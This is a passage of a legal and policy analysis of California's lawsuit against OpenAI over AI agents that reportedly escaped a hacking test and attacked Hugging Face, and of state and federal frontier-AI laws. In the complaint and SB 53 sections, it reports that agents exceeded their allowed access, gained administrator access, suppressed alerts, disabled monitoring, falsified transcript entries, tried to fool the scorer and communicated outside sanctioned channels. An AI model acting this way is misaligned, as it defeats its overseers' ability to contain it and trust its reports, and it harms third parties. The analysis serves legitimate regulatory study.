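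### California's complaint

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, already had some authority over OpenAI because a charity controlled it, and he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing POLITICO, says he obtained a binding agreement requiring security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. In late September he served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

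The California Attorney General's Office sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately leaves them off or removes them during experiments and training. The company had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the testing environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.

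The complaint also alleges that agents attacked databases of code used in many applications, public information websites, and foreign government databases containing health information. Some agents allegedly compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

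The number is hard to interpret without a definition of "loss of control". It could cover both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into a company, and the state has yet to prove how serious the incidents were. The figure is still legally useful because it suggests that the Hugging Face incident was part of a pattern and that similar incidents are likely. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

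OpenAI says California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other laboratories may have the same problem, but that is a weak defence, since a factory can't excuse its pollution by pointing to other factories. The improvements could matter more in court, because a judge will be less willing to order changes if OpenAI has already made them and another incident is unlikely. Bonta answers that the danger continues, citing OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and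 disable monitoring.

### What the state must prove

Public nuisance began as a way for the English Crown to deal with people who blocked roads or fouled rivers. Under California's Civil Code of 1872, a nuisance includes anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people at once. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, which means weighing its seriousness against the usefulness of the activity. It must also show that OpenAI caused or helped to cause the interference.

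OpenAI can argue that a break-in is a private wrong against the company whose servers the agents entered, and that a handful of private wrongs don't add up to a public one. The complaint seems to anticipate this by treating the agents much like a hazard on a public road. It argues that they could put at risk any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' experiments.

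Litigants will also dispute whether a danger can be a public nuisance before it causes any damage. Courts have long treated explosives stored in the middle of a town as a nuisance even when they haven't exploded. If a judge accepts the comparison, public nuisance could cover a loss of control over an AI agent that damages nothing, which the GDPR and product liability law can't do. But the judge would have to decide how likely and how serious the danger is, and the experts who know most about these agents work for OpenAI and its rivals.

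Past attempts to extend public nuisance law have had mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for homes decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous, and they later agreed to pay $305 million. In November 2021 a California judge rejected nuisance claims against opioid manufacturers, and Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million award in a similar case, holding that the state's nuisance law did not extend to the marketing and sale of a lawful product. The case against OpenAI is more traditional because California is complaining about the company's own operations, as it might about fumes from a refinery, rather than about what customers did with a product.

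The state's other claim uses the Unfair Competition Law, which bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, not only those that harm competition. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law. It can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the Attorney General doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the deception or lost money. The meaning of "unfair" is less settled, but courts often weigh the harm a practice does against the reasons for it. California's Supreme Court has said the law is broad because it has to deal with the "innumerable new schemes" that people might invent.

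The two claims have different weaknesses. The deception claim depends on OpenAI's promises about its tests, while the public nuisance claim doesn't. If the judge thinks a few intrusions are too limited to be a public nuisance, the state can still argue that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

| Element | Export controls | Public nuisance | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Goods, software and technical information | Almost any harmful condition or activity | Business practices |
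| Whom it binds | Whoever makes the export | Whoever causes or helps to cause the nuisance | Businesses, including developers |
| What event triggers it | Sending an item abroad, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign national | Substantial and unreasonable interference with the public; no sale or release needed | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice; no sale of the model needed |
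| Which harms count | Damage to national security or foreign policy | Harm to a community, perhaps including serious danger | Harm to the public, consumers or competitors |
| What an authority or court can order | Licences, refusals and penalties | Removal of the nuisance | Changes in conduct and civil penalties |

On paper, California's two laws fit the Hugging Face incident better than the GDPR, the DSA or the EU AI Act do. They bind OpenAI as the operator of a test and apply to an unreleased model, largely because neither law mentions computers.

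Florida's Attorney General's Office used the same combination of state deceptive practices law and public nuisance in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT's effects on users, including addiction among minors. These laws are broad enough that they can cover both a teenager's dependence on a chatbot and an attack by hundreds of agents on a server, but they don't specify in advance what a company must do.

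### What a judge could order

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, abate the alleged nuisance and give up profits from the conduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, where the violations included large numbers of separate brochures and other communications.

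A court order about testing would matter more than money. A judge could require OpenAI to keep certain models off the internet, monitor agents continuously, report escapes or let an outside expert inspect its systems. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to provide the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. The court could start from that policy, since holding a company to its own policy is easier than designing one in court, but this would also give other developers a reason to promise less in theirs.

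A general order to test models safely would probably not work. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain "reasonable" data security, because the order did not say what the company had to do. Broad laws make it easier to bring a case about a new technology, but they leave out details that, in California, would have to be supplied by a judge after hearing paid experts from both sides, or by a settlement.

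A settlement could resemble Meta's agreement with the states over teenage users, and would likewise bind only the company that signed it.

### The frontier AI law that the title page leaves out

California had a law written for this kind of model. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The complaint's title page lists only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on abating public nuisances, and the introduction doesn't invoke SB 53 either. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of it could be an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

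The wording of the complaint suggests some reasons for this choice. Its main accusation is that OpenAI ran dangerous tests without enough protection, and its goal is for a court to change how the company works. SB 53 mainly requires companies to tell the public and the state what they are doing, while nuisance law allows a judge to deal with the dangerous activity itself.

The complaint also presents OpenAI as an ordinary business with ordinary responsibilities. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", much as the legal scholar Kate Klonick did in July. This older framing gives the court a company to blame, and judges know how to deal with one that ignored warnings about a hazard. But the complaint also uses the newer framing to show why the danger is serious. It counts losses of control and quotes current and former OpenAI employees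 who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

Private groups have used similar arguments to seek more. In September a nonprofit law group sued OpenAI over the same attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. On 12 November four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law alone. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) says the suit aims to halt further development. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and quotes their executives' warnings about extinction.

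That suit is unlikely to succeed. Since 2004 private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it held that staff time spent responding to a practice can count. Even so, a judge may well think that legislators should decide whether to stop the development of frontier AI. Bonta doesn't have to show a loss of his own, and he is asking for much less.

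### Why federal agencies have less room

A federal agency that tried to regulate AI testing under an equally broad statute would face two obstacles that California's Attorney General doesn't. The Supreme Court created or strengthened both between 2022 and 2024.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned how the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate power stations. The Clean Air Act of 1970 requires the agency to base certain pollution limits on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency decided that such a system could include replacing coal power with gas, wind and solar. Earlier limits under this part of the Act had mostly been based on making each plant run more cleanly. The Court held, by six votes to three, that an agency claiming power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, a rule known as the major questions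 doctrine. The majority cited the FDA's defeat over cigarettes as a precedent, and held it against the agency that it had newly discovered the power in an old, seldom-used section of the Act. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that Congress uses broad words so that agencies can deal with problems it can't foresee.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen objected to paying for government-required observers on their boats. The fisheries agency thought its statute allowed the charge. Under a 1984 precedent known as *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves which reading is best. An agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it since.

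An agency that reinterprets an old statute to deal with AI will usually be departing from its first reading, so courts will give its view less weight. This makes an early framing harder to escape. The major questions doctrine adds to the difficulty if the new reading gives the agency power over a whole industry. The FTC, for example, could probably sue one developer for lying about its safety tests, because that is an ordinary use of its power over deceptive practices. It would very likely lose if it used the same statute to require a licence for every large training run.

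Export controls are partly protected from these rulings. *Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, from which Congress exempted most export decisions, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess the president on national security. But in February 2026 the Court held, again by six votes to three, that a 1977 emergency powers law did not authorise President Trump's tariffs, although only three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. An administration that wants to act quickly against an AI company still has a legal reason to describe the danger as foreign.

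Neither doctrine applies to Bonta's case, because both concern the authority Congress has given federal agencies. A state judge will interpret the Unfair Competition Law and decide whether OpenAI broke it, and Bonta isn't asking anyone to defer to his reading. California's legislature meant the law to be open-ended, so applying it to AI agents doesn't conflict with an older, narrower purpose the way applying drug law to cigarettes did.

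State law has other weaknesses. Congress could override it, and a court could refuse to punish a company that had no fair warning of what the law required. A state also can't easily regulate tests run elsewhere, though this matters less in California, where many leading companies are based.

### "No AI exemption"

In April 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". She was warning companies that her agency would enforce existing law vigorously. Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, uses nearly the same phrase to argue for going slowly on new regulation. He writes that general laws deal with conduct and harm whatever the technology, and that judges learn from real disputes, while a statute written during a panic could entrench mistaken assumptions. He cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air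 Canada responsible for a refund policy its chatbot had invented.

The claim that existing law applies to AI is well supported. *People v. OpenAI* may extend that law to tests of unreleased models, which several newer and more detailed laws don't cover. Khan's phrase doesn't settle whether existing law is enough. For a general law to be enough, officials have to learn of a danger and deal with it in time, and their successors have to keep dealing with it.

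California did poorly on the first two. Its investigation began after the attack, and by its own account it still lacked a full list of incidents when it sued four months later. Neither of the laws it relied on gave it a routine right to inspect OpenAI's tests beforehand. The FTC's record shows the third weakness. In 2024, under Khan, the agency brought a case against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate false product reviews, and obtained an order stopping the company from selling the feature. In December 2025, with the statute and the facts unchanged, the agency set the order aside because a new majority thought the old one had gone too far.

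Chisholm accepts that some dangers may justify a rule before anyone is hurt, if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law is inadequate and design a remedy that fits it. Loss of control arguably meets his conditions. The danger has a name and a documented example, and lawsuits usually start after an agent has escaped. His case for waiting is much stronger for invented refund policies, where a court can remedy the harm by making the airline pay.

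### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart think that relying on old laws makes matters worse over time. They call this problem regulatory debt and say it accumulates when governments rely on laws written for other purposes, industries and political conditions instead of passing suitable ones. They give the Anthropic export order as an example of a quick fix. They borrow the idea of debt from software, where in 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hurried code to a loan, because it lets a team deliver something sooner but makes each later change harder, until the team must stop and rebuild.

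Encryption shows how a rule can keep affecting a technology after officials relax it. Companies built weak "export-grade" encryption into their products to comply with American export rules, and the code remained in browsers and on websites long after the government relaxed those rules in 2000. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern software into using it and then read supposedly secure traffic.

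But applying an older law to a new technology doesn't always hamper later rules. When Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, it ordered the agency to reissue, with some changes, the sales and advertising limits it had tried to impose in 1996. The failed attempt had served as a first draft for the later law. The California case may also help legislators by revealing how often agents escape and which safeguards fail, information they would otherwise struggle to get.

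The difference seems to depend on what other people build on the borrowed law. Software companies built export-grade encryption into products that lasted for decades. The Anthropic order ended within three weeks and probably had few lasting effects, so its main harm was unpredictability. A court order against OpenAI would last longer. If other laboratories arranged their testing around one judge's conditions, they might later resist a different national standard. That would fit the idea of debt, but it hasn't happened yet.

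Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection. They include competition and data protection because AI companies depend on data, cloud computing and app stores, markets that the pair say Congress never properly regulated. They are sceptical of a proposal from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA works, they argue, only because it enforces nearly a century of securities law under the supervision of a government agency, and AI has no comparable law.

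The argument against relying on FINRA alone is convincing, but the case for one agency with so many tasks is less so. Data protection and competition already have their own statutes, officials and professional communities, and a new agency would have to take over or share those officials' work. Like the FDA and APHIS, it would also start with a definition of the problem. An agency founded mainly to curb the power of large technology companies might hire economists and privacy lawyers, and consider an AI agent's escape from a test outside its remit.

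## Laws written for frontier AI in California, New York, Illinois and Congress

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These laws address "catastrophic risk" rather than personal data, exports or products on sale, and they count a model that escapes its developer's control as one source of that risk. California's SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU AI Act may not cover. But SB 53's clause on reporting a loss of control applies only if someone dies or is injured, and New York and Illinois copied that clause.

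### How AI first entered state politics

Well before state legislators considered catastrophic risks from AI, they were regulating it as a new development in familiar subjects such as hiring and insurance. A 2019 Illinois law requires employers to get job applicants' consent before using AI to assess their video interviews. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using personal data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate.

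For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They also wrote four case studies of AI regulation that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022. In both the survey and the case studies, they found broad support from Republicans and Democrats, even for binding rules.

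They attribute this to the fact that neither party yet owned the issue. Advocates could therefore choose the policy area where a bill would meet least conflict, which Jacobson and her co-authors call "subsystem shopping". For example, advocates could present a bill about algorithms that set insurance prices as routine insurance regulation or as a measure on racial justice, but the racial justice label would draw the bill into a much older fight. Subsystem shopping is a search for a friendly subject, with its own experts, lobbyists and habits of argument, rather than for a friendly institution, as in Baumgartner and Jones's venue shopping. Academics whom both parties trusted also helped.

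Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, although the sample resembled state legislators as a whole, with slightly more Republicans. The case studies include only bills that passed, so they can't show how often badly placed bills failed. Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity was closing as lobbying became better organised and each party attached AI to its own issues.

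Advocates of frontier AI laws instead tried to create a new policy area. So far it has been less partisan than the study might suggest. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies the Illinois bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first attempt, SB 1047, in February 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of dangers as severe as human extinction. The Senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendments before the bill cleared the legislature that August.

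SB 1047 would have regulated what developers did, starting before training began. A developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft of the model and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

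Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, even though smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 follows their report, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

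The new law dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the audits, and relied on disclosure instead. It kept a threshold based on the scale of training, even though this was the feature Newsom had criticised most.

| Element | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended 2026) | Illinois law (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and some models built on them | Models that took over 10^26 operations to train | As in California | As in California |
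| Whom it binds | Their developers | Their developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California, if the model has a link to Illinois |
| What event triggers it | The start of training | Release, internal use or a serious incident | As in California, plus registration | As in California, plus registration and a yearly audit |
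| Which harms count | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or similar | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | As in California | As in California |
| What the authority can seek | Court orders, and penalties tied to the cost of training | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

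### SB 53 and the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a catastrophic risk by what a model does and how much damage could follow. The listed behaviours include carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". OpenAI's agents did both, but the known damage was far below the law's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

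SB 53's duty to manage risk applies before any harm occurs. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they handle catastrophic risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send a summary of any assessment of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with natural disasters. OpenAI could argue that testing a prototype is not "internal use", a term SB 53 doesn't define. The argument looks weak because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and storage. On this point, SB 53 fits the incident better than any of the European laws.

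The duty to report is much narrower. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and SB 53 lists four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

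Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was too small to count as a catastrophe, so only deception could have made the attack reportable. There is a reasonable case that it did. The agents falsified some entries in their transcripts, tried to fool the automated scorer and communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. SB 53 excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. It is harder to say whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI might answer that stealing a few credentials is far from causing $1 billion in damage, while the state might reply that the clause is meant to cover warnings such as hundreds of agents attacking a company together.

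The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year, starting in January 2027. Those totals could be very low even if models often escape. California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, but each of those events was reportable as a loss of control only if it injured someone.

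Employees could fill part of the gap, because SB 53 lets staff who handle these risks tell the Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public before anyone is hurt, and bars the company from punishing them. But once the Attorney General knows of a danger, the only remedy under SB 53 is a fine. The law doesn't empower anyone to stop a test or order a company to contain its agents, which SB 1047 might have allowed through a court.

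### How New York came to copy California

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature approved in June 2025 had a broader definition of a safety incident, borrowed from SB 1047 (New York State Senate, *RAISE act*, 2025). It counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event gave evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The failure of an important technical control could also count. Under that text, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours.

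Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the legislature's text and adopted the definitions in California's SB 53. In the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the four kinds of critical safety incident match California's almost word for word, including the requirement of death or bodily injury. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the Attorney General lost the express power to seek a court order. The law firm Fisher Phillips calls the result "narrower and less punitive" in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

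Industry pressure explains much of the retreat. By late 2025, a political group funded by AI investors was already campaigning against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly. But pressure alone doesn't explain why New York adopted California's exact words. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* presents the amendment as a move to align the two states. With a shared text, companies can reuse their compliance work, and legislators can point to a law that is already operating. This is an early stage of what Pierson calls increasing returns, because each state that adopts the definition makes it harder for the next one to choose another.

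New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, kept some features of its own. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office and pay for its work. The office can write rules, and may consider requiring more reports if they would help safety and transparency. It might require reports of escapes that injured nobody, although a company could object that this bypasses the statute's definition.

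### Illinois and the first auditors

Illinois followed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows that the Illinois law uses the same thresholds and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Like New York's law, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describe an emerging patchwork. The first description is more accurate for the definitions, because the laws differ mostly in deadlines, registration and enforcement.

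The important addition in Illinois is an outside audit, which SB 53 left out. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and much of the law requires developers to follow frameworks they wrote themselves, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

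The most important effect of the audits may be the profession they create. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the AI safety community time to build expertise and infrastructure. Latham & Watkins point out that accountants and compliance consultants may know too little about AI safety, and that safety researchers may have little experience of formal audits. Whoever fills these jobs will have a career tied to the framework and to catastrophic risk, much as the GDPR tied half a million data protection officers to personal data. They would have an interest in keeping the law, which supporters of AI safety should welcome, but they would also have an interest in keeping its definitions.

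### Compute and revenue as proxies

All three state laws use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify dangerous models. The threshold is a proxy for capability, but research suggests that training compute is becoming a less reliable measure of it.

*DeepSeek-R1*, a paper published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, gives the clearest example. The underlying model activates about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two figures together and then by six, a common rule of thumb for estimating training compute, gives roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. An experimental version's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students,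 rose from 15.6% to 71%.

DeepSeek also tried two ways of improving a much smaller model. Reinforcement learning applied directly to it brought its score on the same competition to 47%. Training it on examples written by R1, a method known as distillation, brought its score to 72.6% by transferring ability that DeepSeek had already paid to develop in R1.

SB 53 deals with part of this problem by adding the computing used for reinforcement learning and other later training to the total. It doesn't appear to count the computing used to train a model's teacher. New York's original bill covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, but the amendment removed that clause too.

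Developers can also improve a model without much further training. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the techniques they surveyed, such as giving a model tools or letting it check its own work, improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A few matched an increase of more than twentyfold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also worked together, so the group's abilities depended on more than the training of any one model.

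The threshold still has advantages. A company can calculate whether a model will exceed the threshold before training it, but can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists. The leading developers, whose models are the most likely to escape control, are probably well above the threshold. The threshold will work less well for companies a year or two behind them.

The revenue threshold could fail sooner. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year while planning to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. If a company like that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations while its revenue was below $500 million, SB 53 would require it to report critical incidents, but not to write a framework or assess its internal use of the model. Even the reporting duty would have little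 force, since the penalties in SB 53 apply only to large developers. The first version of New York's law defined a large developer by its spending on computing, which would have covered such a company. Revenue measures success in the market, so the threshold brings back some of the product framing that SB 53 otherwise avoids.

Changing these numbers will not be easy. Late amendments to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who is covered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Instead, the state's technology department will recommend new definitions each year, and the legislature must vote on them. In Congress, the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. That would spare small companies from rules meant for large ones, but if dangerous models are becoming cheaper to train,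 the regulator would need to lower the thresholds.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, but its drafts show which parts of the state laws are becoming fixed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a critical safety incident in the draft did not require actual harm. The deaths or damage in the draft's definition of catastrophic risk also did not have to come from a single incident.

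The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, restored the single-incident requirement and repeated most of California's definition of catastrophic risk. But it listed "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident without mentioning injury. The June draft predates the Hugging Face attack, so the drafters had seen the weakness in the state definition before the attack exposed it. Drafters therefore had a strong tendency to copy earlier definitions but could depart from them. The July text doesn't define loss of control, however, so companies could still dispute whether they must report an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website.

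In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for the bill to include language on containing AI, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. By December Trahan had revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and two rivals had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
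|---|---|---|---|
| Main supporters | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards and power to block release |

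All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican supporter, Maloy. This fits Jacobson and colleagues' warning that legislators find it harder to agree once they move from study and disclosure to stronger tools.

The bills would treat an attack like the one on Hugging Face differently. MONITOR would require approval before release, but OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well. But OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so requiring tests of more models would not help unless the tests were also secure. Subramanyam's idea of containment language would address test security directly. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would spare a victim like Hugging Face many of the difficulties of an ordinary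 negligence claim.

SAFE goes furthest beyond the state laws by letting the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long.

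### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Each proposal puts its regulator in the Commerce Department, for the practical reason that Commerce already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main group of AI testers. Legislators likewise put tobacco under the FDA in 2009 partly because the experts were there.

The Commerce Department's existing work could also shape how it regulates AI. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology writes measurement methods and voluntary standards, and the June draft would give CAISI similar work on AI security, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Another bureau runs export controls, and that same month the department treated the danger from Anthropic's models as a matter of foreign access. The department's broader mission is to promote American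 business. A regulator in this setting would probably be good at measuring capabilities and alert to foreign theft, but it might be slower to halt a leading American company's research over a danger that no foreign rival had caused.

The July FRONTIER text gives some support to that worry. It calls safeguards adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Drug law uses a similar balance, but a drug's benefits and risks usually fall on the same patient, while an AI model's benefits might be economic growth and its risks might fall on people who never use it. Officials who spend their careers promoting industry may estimate the benefits generously. Congress created a similar conflict in 1954, when it made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power, and it split up the agency twenty years later.

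Who leads the office could matter as much as which department houses it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill let the Commerce Secretary appoint the new Under Secretary for AI Security without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. An appointee with so little independence could quickly change the office's course. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in 2025.

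However, a clear statute can direct an agency to depart from its habits. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July bill let the Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act's clauses on the pace of research and human oversight would give Commerce work it has never done. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new independent agency, which would avoid the conflict with trade promotion but would have to recruit all its testers.

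### Everyday harms

Many critics think laws about catastrophe neglect the people AI is already hurting. In 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors replied to the open letter calling for a pause in AI training. They argued that talk of hypothetical future minds distracts from exploited workers, stolen data and synthetic media that spreads falsehoods, and that regulation should hold companies responsible for what they build now. The objection applies to state laws such as SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk does not cover an algorithm that wrongly denies thousands of people a loan or a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself.

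Supporters can reply that these laws don't replace any others. The duties in SB 53 are "cumulative" with those under existing law, and two weeks after signing it Newsom signed a separate law on companion chatbots that includes protections for children and rules on suicidal users. The two camps also don't always compete. In September 2026 Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen joined the Future of Life Institute and other groups in asking Senate leaders for binding federal standards on catastrophic risk. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), says that other measures, including child safety rules for chatbots, also "deserve Congress's attention".

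That is a good answer to the objection that the laws displace other protections. It is a weaker answer to concerns about attention and money, because legislators have limited time and the new offices and auditors will specialise in catastrophes. The definition may also be too narrow to cover the danger it was written for. If agents escaped a hundred times and did $20 million of damage each time, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would reach SB 53's threshold.
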